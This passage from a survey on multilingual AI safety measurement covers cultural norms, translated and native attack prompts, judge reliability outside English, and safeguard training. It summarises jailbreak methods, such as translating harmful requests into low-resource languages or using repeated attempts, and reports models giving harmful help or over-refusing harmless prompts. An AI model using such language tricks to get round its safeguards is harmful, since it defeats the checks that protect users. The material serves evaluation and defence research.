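That is a reasonable estimate of how much local norms lower performance when people agree about them. It leaves out the disputed cases, which are presumably harder for a machine too, but it isn't obvious what the correct answer is when four local annotators can't agree.

The benchmark also has safeguards classify answers. In this task the share of harmful items is nearly equal, at about 39% in the norm set and 42% in the general set, and the average score still fell by 21 points. However, the benchmark counts sensitive answers as harmful, and they make up 85% of the "harmful" answers in the norm set. This comparison therefore removes the imbalance but depends on the disputed labels.

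Part of the remaining gap may also come from differing instructions rather than missing knowledge. The annotators had an extra rule that a text must be culturally appropriate for people living in the country. The chat models that served as safeguards received a list of 14 hazard categories, such as violent crime, privacy and elections, which did not mention taboos. A model could correctly identify an act as taboo in Myanmar and still answer "safe" because taboos were not on its list.

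The team tried adding an instruction to consider the norms of the relevant country. This raised the score of SEA-LION, a version of Gemma with additional training on Southeast Asian text, by 3.5 points in English and 7.3 in the regional languages, but slightly lowered the scores of Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4o. Without the instruction, SEA-LION had done no better than the ordinary Gemma 3 27B. Since the instruction didn't say what the norms were, the regional training had apparently given SEA-LION some useful knowledge that it did not use without the instruction. This evidence comes from only one model.

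General knowledge of a country is also a poor guide to what its people consider harmful. Llama Guard flagged a request for a newsletter saying that people in Myanmar may touch monks without permission, although the annotators considered the request fine. It passed a request for a blog post saying that criticising Buddhism is acceptable, which they considered harmful. A model that knew only that Myanmar is a devout country could not tell which request was harmful.

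Local names and local norms cause different problems. Safeguards still rank plainly harmful prompts above harmless ones when the prompts contain local names, although Neuwinger and colleagues found that the names change which requests succeed. Local norms make the ranking worse, by roughly 10 points. A pipeline that replaces foreign names with local ones will reproduce the problem with names but mostly miss the one with norms, because a request to do something taboo in Myanmar has no harmful English original to adapt.

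### Knowing a norm and noticing a breach

Choi and colleagues also test norms in the cultural half of *XL-SafetyBench*. The users in these prompts mean no harm but are about to do something that will offend people, such as throwing away bread in Türkiye, and a good answer would warn them. As with the benchmark's attacks, models proposed candidates and native speakers made the final choice. They kept 20 sensitivities for each of ten countries, from unlucky gifts to laws that visitors break by accident.

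The team tested each sensitivity with one short question that asked directly about the planned act and five longer prompts that mentioned it as a minor detail of a larger everyday task. Ten leading models recognised the problem in 83.2% of the direct questions but only 49.9% of the longer prompts, and all ten did worse on the longer prompts.

The models therefore knew most of these norms but failed to apply them. Norm prompts in Southeast Asia name the taboo outright, like the direct questions, so a test built that way may make models look more aware than they would be in ordinary use. The users in this test are all innocent, so it doesn't show whether an attacker could exploit the models' failure to apply norms by hiding a taboo request inside a mundane one.

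Recognition on the longer prompts averaged 69.5% for the United States and under 40% for India and Türkiye. When the team changed the language of the prompts, models recognised more problems in English than in the non-European languages, but fewer in English than in the European ones. Part of India's low score therefore comes from difficulty reading Hindi rather than a lack of knowledge about India.

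Training a model for a country was not enough to fix this. Most of the 27 country-specific models recognised fewer than 15% of the problems, and several recognised none. A model's resistance to attacks is also not a good predictor of its cultural awareness. The two were correlated across the ten leading models, but mostly because of three open models with very different results. Among the other seven, the correlation was weak enough to be due to chance, so a team with a good attack test for a rare language still needs a separate test of norms.

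### Literal and natural wording in four African languages

A translated prompt may also be phrased in a way that no native speaker would use. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (Oppong, Sahil and colleagues, 2026) examines this in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili with a dataset called LoDNA. The team took Do-Not-Answer, an English collection of questions that a model should refuse, ran it through Google Translate and had native speakers correct the results. Native speakers on the team then reworked each literal version into something closer to what people in their community would say.

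Judges are unreliable in these languages, so the team looked at the models' internal activity instead of scoring their answers. As a model reads a prompt, each of its layers produces a hidden state, which is a long list of numbers representing the text so far. Earlier research had found that harmful and harmless prompts differ along a particular direction in the space of hidden states, and that this direction is closely tied to refusal. To find it, the team averaged the hidden states of harmful English prompts and subtracted the average for harmless ones:

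$$r_{\text{en}} = \mu(\text{harmful English}) - \mu(\text{harmless English})$$

The same subtraction for prompts in another language gives a second vector, $r_\ell$. The "retained component" measures how much of the English direction this vector contains:

$$\text{retained component} = \frac{r_{\text{en}} \cdot r_\ell}{r_{\text{en}} \cdot r_{\text{en}}} \times 100$$

The dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the products. The result is 100% if harmful Twi prompts shift the hidden state as far in the refusal direction as harmful English prompts do, 0% if they don't shift it in that direction at all, and negative if they shift it the opposite way.

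For Twi in Mistral 7B, the retained component at the reported layer is 3.7% with literal prompts (0.173 divided by 4.70) and 2.4% with reworked prompts (0.112 divided by 4.70).

The team calculated this for four languages in three models (Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B). In 11 of the 12 combinations, the retained component was below 10% for both versions of the prompts. The exception was Swahili in Llama, at 27%. For the literal prompts, the retained component was negative in six combinations. Reworking the prompts lowered the figure in ten of the 12 combinations, but only by about one percentage point on average, so nearly all of the loss on this measure came from switching out of English.

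Oppong and colleagues also compared the vectors for literal and reworked prompts and found cosine similarities from 0.95 to 0.996, where 1 means the same direction. They take this to mean that the models represent the two versions as the same concepts.

That number is less informative than it looks. Both vectors start from the same harmless average, and the harmless texts came from different sources than the harmful ones. For Twi they came from a collection of parallel sentences, and for the other languages from a general set of instructions. Each vector therefore includes the difference between those texts and Do-Not-Answer questions, which has nothing to do with harm. Imagine that this difference contributes 10 units to both vectors, while harm contributes 1 unit to the literal vector and −1 to the reworked one. The vectors are then (10, 1) and (10, −1), and their cosine similarity is

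$$\frac{10 \times 10 - 1 \times 1}{10^2 + 1^2} = \frac{99}{101} \approx 0.98$$

even though harm pushes them in opposite directions. The same mismatch of sources may also have lowered the retained components themselves. The one-point difference between literal and reworked prompts is sounder, because the harmless average cancels out when one is subtracted from the other.

The rewording may have been slight. In the published Swahili examples, the reworked question about a fake bank account replaces one word for "fake" with another, and a question about stolen goods changes a single phrase. The result suggests that a translation corrected by a native speaker is a decent stand-in for natural phrasing. It doesn't extend to harms that exist only in Ghana or Ethiopia, because every question was first written in English.

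Reworking moved Hausa prompts 2 to 3 points away from the refusal direction in all three models. In Amharic, it made almost no difference in two models and moved prompts slightly towards the refusal direction in the third. This matches the pattern found by Neuwinger and colleagues, where local names usually made attacks more successful in Hausa and less successful in Amharic. With only two languages, the match could easily be a coincidence, especially as the prompts and most of the models were different.

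The team did not change the models' hidden states to see whether refusals would follow, so the hidden-state results do not establish how the models would behave. They did estimate how likely the models were to begin an answer with one of a list of standard refusals, such as "I'm sorry" or its Swahili equivalent. The average was 1.05% for literal prompts and 1.15% for reworked ones, so the wording again made little difference. This does not mean the models complied about 99% of the time, because the estimate excludes refusals in other words and the many confused answers.

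Native speakers who read the outputs found that Qwen had answered a Twi question in French, apologising that the question seemed to be in Wolof. Mistral produced strings that are not Amharic words, but it also gave one coherent Swahili answer that went along with a request about stolen goods. The researchers cite that answer as a case of a model understanding a harmful request and failing to refuse it. Poor command of a language and failure to refuse would both show up as a weak refusal signal, but only the second is a safety problem in the usual sense. The models are also small and, according to the researchers, had no safety training in African languages. Larger models may well behave differently.

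### Native text that nobody wrote as an attack

*LinguaSafe* (Ning, Gu and colleagues, 2025) combines native, translated and transcreated prompts in a benchmark of about 45,000 items in 12 languages, including Hungarian, Serbian, Malay and Bengali. This mix could allow a direct comparison of the three kinds of prompt, but the paper reports scores by language and type of harm, not by the origin of the text. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, had a vulnerability score of 6 in Thai and 28 in Hungarian (lower is better), but readers can't tell whether native or translated items were responsible for the difference.

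The native portion would be awkward to compare anyway, because most of it is text from forums and social media, where people address one another and not a chatbot. Tasawong and colleagues make the same objection to RabakBench, a safety test for Singapore whose prompts come from online forums. An insult from a forum is useful for testing a content filter, but it contains no request for a model to carry out.

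Ning and colleagues also used two safeguard models, one of them Llama Guard 3, to select harmful texts from their collection. Harmful texts that the models failed to recognise were unlikely to be included. Since the main reason for collecting native text is to find harms that existing safeguards overlook, this filter may have removed the most valuable texts. Native speakers could read a sample of the rejected texts to estimate how many harmful ones were lost.

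For the transcreated portion, Google Translate or a language model drafted the items, and a language model then looked for errors and rewrote the weaker drafts. Humans then reviewed the results. In a check of 500 Bengali and Malay items, plain translation by a language model contained errors in 71% of the Bengali items and 36% of the Malay ones. After the full process, the rates were 12% and 3%.

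The Bengali figure is alarming for anyone who uses unreviewed translations, but it doesn't measure how many of the errors changed what a prompt asked for. The error scheme covers everything from punctuation to mistakes that make a text incomprehensible. In the audit of translated HarmBench requests mentioned earlier, nearly all had kept their harmful intent, so a faulty translation can still be recognisably the same request.

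The reviewers were also allowed to make an item more harmful than the English original, but not less harmful. This keeps the items from becoming milder in translation, but if a model did worse on the transcreated items, some of the difference might come from stronger requests rather than better localisation.

Ning and colleagues cite a direct comparison from earlier work on PolygloToxicityPrompts, a collection of 425,000 prompts in 17 languages. In that work, models produced more toxic output in response to naturally occurring text than to translated text. This counts against using translations in place of natural text, at least for toxic language. However, the prompts are fragments of web text, not attempts to get help with something harmful.

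The Aya red-teaming set is closer to what is needed. According to Choi and colleagues, people curated its harmful prompts directly in eight languages and labelled each one "global" or "local". With about 8,000 prompts, it is large enough to compare universal and local harms within the same language, so differences between languages don't affect the comparison. It can't be used to test whether translations work, because the global prompts are not translations. A local prompt may also be harder simply because its author was more inventive.

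The attacks in *XL-SafetyBench* allow a similar comparison. They cover 50 kinds of harm for each country. Half are the same for every country, such as voice phishing or election disinformation, and half are specific to that country. The team produced both sets of attacks in the same way, so a difference in how often they succeed would be fairly good evidence about local harms.

Comparisons between countries are much less informative. Against ten leading models, the attacks succeeded 34.5% of the time for the United States, 38.7% for Indonesia, 48.3% for Spain, 52.8% for South Korea and 57.0% for the United Arab Emirates. This order doesn't match the amount of digital text in each language, which would predict a lower rate for Spain than for Indonesia. Each country has its own requests, and some may be easier to grant. The team also kept only attacks that had worked on one of three other models,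 which raises success rates by an amount that may vary by country.

Choi and colleagues say they cannot separate the effects of country and language, because each country appears in only one language. They plan to compare countries that share a language, such as Spain, Mexico and Argentina. That would hold the language roughly constant while the institutions, scams and taboos change, and it needs no translation.

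## How scoring changes the measured gap

Success rates also depend on how the answers are scored, and in weakly supported languages the choice of scorer can make a model look defenceless or almost perfectly safe. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) translated 50 harmful English requests into Scots Gaelic, Hmong, Zulu and Guarani, sent them to three small open models and translated the answers back into English. Of the 150 combinations of request and model, the attack succeeded in 144 according to one scorer, 94 according to another and 4 according to a third.

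### Three scorers

The count of 144 comes from keyword matching, which searches an answer for stock refusal phrases and counts it as a success if there are none. Each request was sent in four languages and counted as a success if at least one answer had no such phrase.

The count of 94 comes from a classifier trained on pairs of answers in which people had marked the one they preferred for being helpful and harmless. A separate model first picks one of the four answers, and the classifier then gives it a risk score. A score above 0.5 counts as a success.

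For the count of 4, the model Qwen3-30B followed the written instructions of StrongREJECT, a published scoring rubric. It decides whether an answer is a refusal ($r$ is 1 if so, otherwise 0) and rates how specific ($s$) and how convincing ($c$) the answer is, each from 1 to 5. The score is

$$z = (1-r)\,\frac{s+c-2}{8}$$

and a success needs more than 0.5. An answer with two ratings of 3 just misses, while a 4 and a 3 give 0.625. Under the instructions, an answer with nothing relevant in it counts as a refusal.

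Nguyen and colleagues read the 50 answers that the selecting model had picked for Vicuna, one of the targets, and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. For example, given the umbrella request in Zulu, a model might reply, "A news item saying that the mayor has banned umbrellas." That reply contains no refusal phrase, so keyword matching counts it as a success. The classifier counted 40 of the 50 Vicuna answers as successes, so it must have included at least 21 of the 31 translations.

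The gap between keyword matching and the rubric was 93 points for the translated attacks, 71 for PAIR (in which one model repeatedly rewords an English request), and only 9 for English persuasion techniques. A model with little ability in a language often produces text that neither refuses nor helps, and keyword matching misclassifies such text. The keyword list may also miss real refusals whose wording changed in translation.

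The scorers cannot simply be ranked from lenient to strict. For requests wrapped in layers of science fiction, the classifier counted no successes, while the rubric counted 56 out of 150.

The figure of 4 may be wrong too, because nobody had checked Qwen3-30B's scores for these answers against human labels. The target models were also small, and two were several years old. A larger model can give real help in Zulu, as GPT-4 did in the 2023 experiment.

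### Four kinds of answer

A model can respond to an attack with a refusal, harmful help, irrelevant or garbled text, or a safe answer that addresses the subject. The ASR is meant to count only harmful help, and it groups the other three together. Suppose a developer sends 100 attacks in English and the same 100 in Khmer, with these results.

| Kind of answer | English | Khmer | Scorers that count it as a success |
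|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal in a stock phrase | 80 | 30 | None |
| Refusal in other words | 0 | 10 | Keyword matching |
| Harmful help | 15 | 10 | All three |
| Request translated back | 0 | 20 | Keyword matching, classifier |
| Other irrelevant or garbled text | 2 | 15 | Keyword matching |
| Safe answer | 3 | 15 | Keyword matching |

Keyword matching gives an ASR of 20% in English and 70% in Khmer, and the classifier gives 15% and 30%. The rubric gives 15% and 10%, so Khmer is safer by that measure. If the developer leaves out irrelevant and garbled answers, 15 of 98 English answers and 10 of 65 Khmer answers give harmful help, or about 15% in both. This comparison also has a weakness, because the requests the model understood in Khmer may be the simpler ones.

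The right rate depends on the question. A Khmer speaker with bad intentions gets less help from this model today, so 10% fairly describes the present danger. But it is weak evidence of how well the safety training works in Khmer, and it could rise as soon as the model's Khmer improves. Akinode and colleagues saw a similar pattern in Amharic. On prompts written for African settings, harmful answers rose from 13% for Grok 3 to 18% for Grok 4.3, while answers that were neither refusals nor real help fell from 50% to 27%.

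Deflections are answers that are neither refusals nor harmful. Across 16 models, moving from English to six African languages lowered the refusal rate from 78.1% to 62.7%, but harmful answers rose only from 15.8% to 17.2%. Deflections rose from 6.1% to 20.1%, which accounts for nearly all of the drop in refusals. In an extreme case, the older GPT-3.5's refusal rate fell from 56% to 18%, yet it gave slightly fewer harmful answers than in English.

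Deflection still includes both safe answers and confused ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro deflected 22% of the English prompts, which it presumably understood, so many of those answers were probably safe ones. The 44% of African-language prompts it deflected therefore can't all count as failures to understand.

*Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* reports an automated audit of answers from four small models, which had to answer harmful requests in Chinese or Hindi after reading a web page that would help with the request. Among the audited answers that a judge had marked as not harmful, only 40.0% were real refusals, while 51.5% either cited difficulty with the language or were unusable. When the requests themselves were in lower-resource languages, the small models' rate of harmful answers after fetching the page fell from 64% to 53%, but the rate for four stronger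 commercial models rose from 47% to 61%. Testing only small models could therefore have made lower-resource languages look safer.

*Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages* used human labels for every answer. In its single-message tests, language clearly affected whether an answer was harmful, harmless or irrelevant, but the difference in harmful answers alone was not statistically significant (p = 0.089). This is only weak evidence that the languages are equally safe, because only 47 prompts passed the translation check and every model gave harmful answers least often in English.

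Harmless requests help separate poor comprehension from poor safety. *SpeechJBB* (2026) tested models that take spoken input. When the speech mixed two languages, the models complied with fewer harmless requests (56%, down from 71%) and deflected more of them. Poor comprehension alone should also have made attacks less successful, but their success rate rose from 16% to 21%, so some of the harmful answers must reflect weaker safety.

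### Refusal and harmful help

Some studies report only refusals. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) found that three models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in high-resource languages and 43.9% in low-resource ones. These rates don't measure how many of the other answers contained usable help. The models' internal activity still distinguished harmful from harmless prompts in the low-resource languages, so the drop was not simply a failure to understand.

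In *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal*, Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) measured refusal and unsafe compliance separately. They kept an English sentence frame and translated the part that states the task, the part that names the harmful content, or both, into Chinese or Spanish. In the umbrella request, "write a news item" might be in Spanish and the rest in English, or the other way round. Two judge models from different companies labelled the answers to 190 harmful requests in nine language combinations.

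In a pilot, the two judges agreed on whether Gemini 2.5 Flash had refused in 97.9% of cases, but one found unsafe help in 6.4% of the answers and the other in 17.4%. The judge with the higher rate flagged nearly everything the other did, which suggests that they differed over how much practical detail makes an answer unsafe. They agreed more closely on the effect of translating the harmful part, which raised the unsafe rate by 11.5 points according to one judge and 9.9 according to the other.

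People also labelled 185 of the answers in the main experiment. Each judge matched the human labels for refusal on all but two or three answers, and those for unsafe help on all but seven or eight. Refusal is therefore easier to score, although unsafe help is closer to what a developer wants to know.

The refusal rate and the unsafe-answer rate can't be calculated from each other. In one combination of languages, 84.7% of answers were refusals and 11.6% were unsafe, so at least 3.7% were neither. In three of four comparisons on Gemini and DeepSeek, models refused about 5 percentage points less often when the harmful part was translated, and they also gave more unsafe help. The refusal differences were not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The two model families added later behaved differently, and a fifth might too. GPT-5.4-mini refused almost everything in every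 combination, while Mistral Small 4 showed a difference of 13.7 percentage points in Spanish.

Studies define refusal differently. Zhou and colleagues count deflections as refusals, StrongREJECT counts irrelevant answers, and Akinode and colleagues count neither. The same garbled Khmer answer could therefore raise the refusal rate in one study and lower it in another.

### Judges outside English

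Before scoring *ROK-FORTRESS*, Lee and colleagues had two people answer 1,489 of its yes/no questions about models' answers. They then tested 24 judge configurations, and all 2,024 majority-vote panels of three, against the human answers. The best panel for the original English prompts scored an F1 of 0.882 there but only 0.754 on Korean prompts set in Korea, where a different panel reached 0.855. Each of the four prompt versions had a different best panel.

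Part of that drop is probably due to chance, because the best of 2,024 panels will usually do worse on new data. The sample was also small, with 97 tasks in 266 versions. Only some tasks have a Korean setting, so each version set in Korea appears to have about 36 tasks. The results for single judges are more convincing, because 13 of 14 agreed less well with people on translated Korean prompts than on the English originals, mostly by 0.05 to 0.15 in Cohen's kappa.

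The panel that Lee and colleagues chose had an F1 between 0.783 and 0.864 across versions, though it was not the best for every one. It also scored every answer, whereas Claude Opus 4.5, the most accurate single judge, refused to score almost a quarter of them. Harm scores from five panels all correlated well with human scores (0.84 to 0.87), so the choice of panel is unlikely to explain the lower harm in Korean.

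African languages are harder for judges to score. Akinode and colleagues asked three native speakers of each language to label answers from five models as harmful, refused or deflected. The table shows the percentage of answers for which each judge matched the speakers' majority label.

| Judge | Amharic | Hausa | Igbo | Chichewa | Swahili | Yorùbá |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 57 | 70 | 58 | 66 | 80 | 61 |
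| Gemini 3.5 | 63 | 76 | 65 | 71 | 75 | 67 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 60 | 74 | 67 | 68 | 72 | 69 |

Newer judges were more accurate in most of the languages, but none got far above 60% in Amharic. Accuracy also depended on which model wrote the answers. In Igbo, GPT-4.1's judgements matched people's on 72% of GPT-5.2's answers but only 45% of GPT-4o's, perhaps because GPT-5.2 refuses more often and plain refusals are easy to recognise.

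Judges can be reliable in some languages other than English. *IndicSafeEval* (2026) reports kappas of 0.84 in Hindi, 0.84 in Bengali and 0.81 in Marathi for a choice between safe and unsafe. *IndicSafe* (2026), which covers 12 South Asian languages and uses four labels, reports a pooled kappa of about 0.64. A pooled kappa could be that high even if the judge were close to guessing in one of the languages. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) reports that some studies pool languages in this way and others check the judge only in English.

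Raw agreement can mislead too. The two judges used by Zhou and colleagues agreed on whether GPT-5.4-mini's answers were unsafe 99.2% of the time, mainly because both labelled almost every answer safe. Of 2,691 answers, one judge labelled 5 unsafe and the other 19, with only one in common. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.08. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found a similar pattern when the same judges scored English answers and their translations. In one category of misuse, their safety verdicts mostly matched, but often at a rate barely above chance.

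### When two rates are comparable

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, compare an attack success rate (ASR) to a survival rate in a drug trial. Both are estimates, and comparing one group's three-year survival with another's two-year survival would be meaningless however large the trial. They argue that comparing two ASRs is sound if they estimate comparable quantities and do so accurately.

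Accuracy can fail even if the same judge scores everything. Let $\alpha$ be the true success rate, TPR the share of harmful answers that the judge catches, and FPR the share of other answers that it wrongly flags. The expected ASR is

$$\text{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$$

In their example, attacks on two systems truly succeed half the time, and the judge scores 80% of each system's answers correctly. For the first system, the judge catches 76% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 16% of harmless ones, so the measured success rate is 46%. For the second, it catches 90% and wrongly flags 30%, so the measured rate is 60%. If the two systems were the same model tested in English and in Khmer, a developer would measure a 14-point gap even though attacks succeed equally often in both languages.

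Using the same procedure in both languages is therefore not enough. Children's scores on an intelligence test, for example, mean little if some of them don't speak the language of the test. Chouldechova and colleagues add that using the same procedure isn't necessary. To measure toxic speech in Canada, a team would need one definition of toxicity but different procedures for English and French. Similarly, a developer comparing Khmer with English might define a successful attack as one that gets usable help with the harmful aim, then have native speakers judge the Khmer responses and a model judge the English ones.

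If Lee and colleagues had used the best panel for each version, each score might have been more accurate, but a difference between English and Korean could have come from the change of panel. Scores from separate procedures can be compared safely only if someone has measured each procedure's errors.

A success rate measures something different when the attacker gets more attempts per request. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a paper that reported a success rate of 89% for its own method, which had 392 attempts per request, and 31% for a rival, which had one. Translation attacks often get extra attempts too. If a model gives harmful help 25% of the time in every language, including English, an attacker who tries four languages independently succeeds on $1 - 0.75^4$, or 68%, of requests. The model is no weaker in those languages than in English, so the fair baseline is four attempts in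 English.

Repeating a request is often enough to get a success. Nguyen and colleagues sent each of their 50 English requests 100 times to Llama 2 without any disguise, and the rubric found at least one success for half of them. A rough manual check gave 42%. Extra attempts also give a judge more chances to make mistakes. With a false-positive rate of 1%, 50 harmless answers to the same request have about a 39% chance of producing at least one false success.

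### What to report

To compare English with Khmer, a developer should make the same number of attempts in each language and count the four kinds of answer separately. The developer should also run a closely matched harmless version of each attack to detect extra caution or poor comprehension. The scorer should not have helped generate the attacks or label the safeguard's training data.

Native speakers should also check the judge in each language and, if possible, for each model. The developer can then correct the measured rate by solving the earlier formula for the true one:

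$$\alpha = \frac{\text{ASR} - \text{FPR}}{\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}}$$

The accuracy of the corrected ASR depends on how well the judge's error rates are known. Suppose the measured ASR in Khmer is 15%, the judge catches 80% of harmful answers, and it wrongly flags 5 of the 100 answers that native speakers called harmless. The true rate would be about 13%. But with only 100 answers, the false-positive rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 11%, which puts the true rate between 6% and 17%, even before counting the uncertainty in the measured ASR and the 80% catch rate. If the English rate is 10%, the developer can't yet tell which language is safer. Having Khmer speakers label several hundred more answers would narrow the range more than adding several thousand synthetic attacks.

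## Training on synthetic data, testing on other data

Synthetic attacks can also be used to train a safeguard or a chat model, but how well the training seems to have worked depends on the test data. Training a safeguard on machine-translated prompts usually helps it recognise other prompts from the same translator, but a developer in Cambodia would rather know how it handles prompts that Khmer speakers write. Some studies test on prompts from the same source as the training data, others on translations of different English collections, and a few on prompts that people wrote in the target language.

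### More prompts from the same source

Shan, Fu and colleagues (*SEALGuard*, 2025) gathered 29,604 English prompts and used Google Translate to translate them into nine languages spoken in Southeast Asia, including Khmer, Lao and Burmese. They trained a safeguard, also called SEALGuard, on 5% of the prompts and tested it on 90%. It caught 97% of the harmful test prompts, with an F1 of 98%, while Llama Guard 3 8B caught 49%. They kept all ten versions of each prompt in the same split, so the safeguard could not succeed by remembering a test prompt it had seen in another language.

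The classifier could, however, succeed by recognising where a prompt came from. The harmless prompts all came from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions for chatbots. The plainly harmful ones came from BeaverTails, a safety dataset, and the rest were harmful requests from four other collections, each disguised in one of nine known ways. A classifier that learned Alpaca's style would get most labels right without detecting harm.

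Other results also suggest that the test was easy. A version of SEALGuard with only 1.5 billion parameters scored 97%. Tasawong and colleagues found that two safeguards from other developers, ShieldGemma 9B and Qwen3Guard 8B, reached an AUPRC of about 94 on the translated prompts. (They give a different account of where the English originals came from, so they may have used another version of the test.)

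Neuwinger and colleagues separated training and test prompts more carefully. They trained chat models on prompts built from 2,000 of their WildGuardMix seeds in 44 languages, then tested them on prompts built from the other 500 seeds and from the 200 HarmBench seeds. The requests in the test were new, but the same model, Gemma, generated the templates and fills for both sets.

Training had two stages. In supervised fine-tuning, each model learned to imitate refusals of the attacks and helpful answers to their harmless twins. General instructions were mixed in and made up about three-quarters of the training signal. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) then used pairs of answers to the same prompt, mostly the model's own, to make the better answer more likely relative to the worse one. By then the models rarely complied with attacks, so this stage mostly trained them to answer harmless prompts.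 For Apertus 8B, only 5,088 of the 58,272 pairs concerned harmful prompts.

The table shows the results, in per cent, before and after both stages. The first two columns of figures give results on the HarmBench prompts, and the last gives the share of problems solved on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics.

| Model | ASR | Over-refusal | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 10.3 → 1.4 | 10.3 → 6.3 | 63.3 → 51.4 |
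| Apertus v1.5 8B | 2.3 → 1.3 | 23.2 → 6.0 | 80.2 → 72.4 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 21.5 → 2.9 | 2.7 → 19.8 | 83.0 → 76.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.9 → 2.0 | 4.5 → 5.3 | 84.0 → 68.5 |

A model from the same family as the judge helped check the training data, which could have biased the scores in favour of the trained models. But two judges from another family rescored a sample of answers from Apertus 8B and Llama 3.1 8B, and their scores still showed drops of 6.5 to 17 points in the attack success rate (ASR).

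Training lowered Olmo's ASR but also made it refuse many more of the harmless twins in languages other than English. Before training, it seldom refused anything in those languages. Its average refusal rate on the harmless twins there rose from 2.7% to 19.8%, and its rate in Swahili rose from 0.3% to 45.1%. The English rate, 10.3% before training, barely changed. Olmo seems to have learned to refuse prompts that look like the attacks without learning to distinguish the attacks from their harmless twins. Some of these refusals may be justified, since human raters questioned many of the "harmless" labels in a sample.

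The loss in mathematics may have little to do with the attacks. Neuwinger and colleagues suspect that the general instructions they mixed in caused it, and their results partly support this. When they trained five base models (models without the maker's instruction training) on the safety data alone, four did about as well in mathematics as before, or better. Apertus v1.5, for example, fell from 67.6% to 66.8% with the safety data alone, but to 58.0% with the full mix. The original Apertus lost about five points either way.

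### Languages left out of the training

Sixteen of the 60 HarmBench languages were missing from the training data. Apertus 8B's attack success rate on translated prompts fell from 11.0% to 2.3% in those languages and from 10.2% to 1.1% in the others. Llama ended at about 2% in both groups. So most of what the models learned carried over to languages that were not in the training data.

Apertus did worse in Zulu and Hausa than the averages suggest. Neither language was in the training data, and Apertus improved only from 12.4% to 9.7% in Zulu and from 11.1% to 6.9% in Hausa. Its average in the other 14 missing languages was 1.4%, so these two account for most of the difference between the groups. Relatedness to the training languages doesn't explain the weak results. Apertus ended at 1.7% in Basque and 1.3% in Georgian, which have no close relatives in the training data, while Zulu is related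 to Swahili, which was in it. Apertus may be less proficient in Zulu and Hausa.

Including a language in the training data does not guarantee a lower ASR in that language either. The data included Amharic, but Olmo's ASR in Amharic rose from 5.8% to 23.1%. After training, Olmo refused none of the harmless Amharic prompts, so it may have learned little about refusing in Amharic. The starting ASR could also have been low because Olmo could not give usable answers to any Amharic prompts before training.

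### Translations of other collections

A developer who can count on this kind of transfer might not need any data in the rare language. In *CREST*, Bansal and Mishra (2025) built a safeguard on that idea. They translated a set of harmful prompts into 100 languages and ran the translations through XLM-R, a model that turns text in any of those languages into vectors. They averaged the vectors for each language and grouped languages with similar averages into eight clusters. From each cluster they chose one or two widely used languages to stand in for the rest, as Hindi does for Sindhi. They then translated 30,000 labelled English examples into the 13 chosen languages.

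The larger version of CREST, with about half a billion parameters, had an average F1 over six tests of 86.3 in English and 84.8 in 11 lower-resource languages that were not in its training data. The drop is small, but 11 languages are far fewer than the 100 that CREST is meant to support. Bansal and Mishra machine-translated the training data and all the non-English versions of the tests, so these scores would not show any failure shared by the translation systems.

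The choice of tests also makes the transfer look better than it is. HarmBench contains only harmful requests, so a classifier that flagged everything would get a perfect F1. CREST scored slightly higher on it in the 11 languages (87.5) than in English (86.9). On the Aegis test, which also has harmless examples, it scored about four points lower in those languages than in English. A classifier that is more likely to flag text in unfamiliar languages would produce this pattern.

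CREST's F1 scores on a multilingual version of XSTest, 67 and 70 for its two sizes, are a further warning. The original XSTest has 200 harmful prompts and 250 harmless ones that resemble them. If the translations keep that mix, flagging every prompt would give a precision of 44% and a recall of 100%, for an F1 of 62, so CREST's scores are not much better.

Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation*, apply a related idea to chat models. Most models refuse reliably in English, so they use the model's English behaviour to train it in other languages. They need translated attacks but no written refusals. One copy of the model, the teacher, gets an attack in Bengali together with the English version and an instruction to reason in English but answer in Bengali. The other copy, the student, gets only the Bengali. Training then makes the student's next-word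 probabilities resemble the teacher's by minimising

$$\sum_t w_t\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_{\text{student}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\,\big\|\,p_{\text{teacher}}(\cdot \mid x, x_{\text{en}}, c, y_{<t})\big)$$

Here $x$ is the Bengali attack, $x_{\text{en}}$ the English one, $c$ the instruction and $y_{<t}$ the answer so far. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two copies give every possible next word the same probability. The weight $w_t$ is large where the teacher is confident and the student disagrees, which tends to happen at words that determine whether the model refuses or complies.

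Qin and colleagues trained models on English, Chinese, Arabic and Bengali attacks from XSafety, a collection of translated prompts, and tested them on ten languages in two other collections. On one of these, MultiJail, Llama 3 8B's attack success rate in Swahili fell from 69.5% to between 4% and 6%, depending on the variant of the method, although Swahili was not in the training data. Qwen 3 8B's rate was still about 64%, but Qin and colleagues count invalid answers as successes, and these made up most of the 64%. In one variant, 57.1% of Qwen's Swahili answers were invalid and 6.7% were unsafe.

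The method also preserved general ability. Fine-tuning Llama 3 8B on written safe answers in the usual way lowered its score on a multilingual mathematics test from 56 to 21, while the better variant of self-distillation raised it to 58. However, the main results do not include harmless requests that resemble attacks, so a model that had started to refuse most Swahili questions about sensitive subjects could have the same low ASR.

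Neuwinger and colleagues also used MultiJail. Their two-stage training lowered Llama 3.1 8B's average ASR outside English from 3.3% to 0.9%. Their starting rate was much lower than Qin and colleagues' for Llama 3 8B (21.2% over all ten languages), but the sizes of the two improvements can't be compared because the models and judges differ.

### A generator that learns from the safeguard's mistakes

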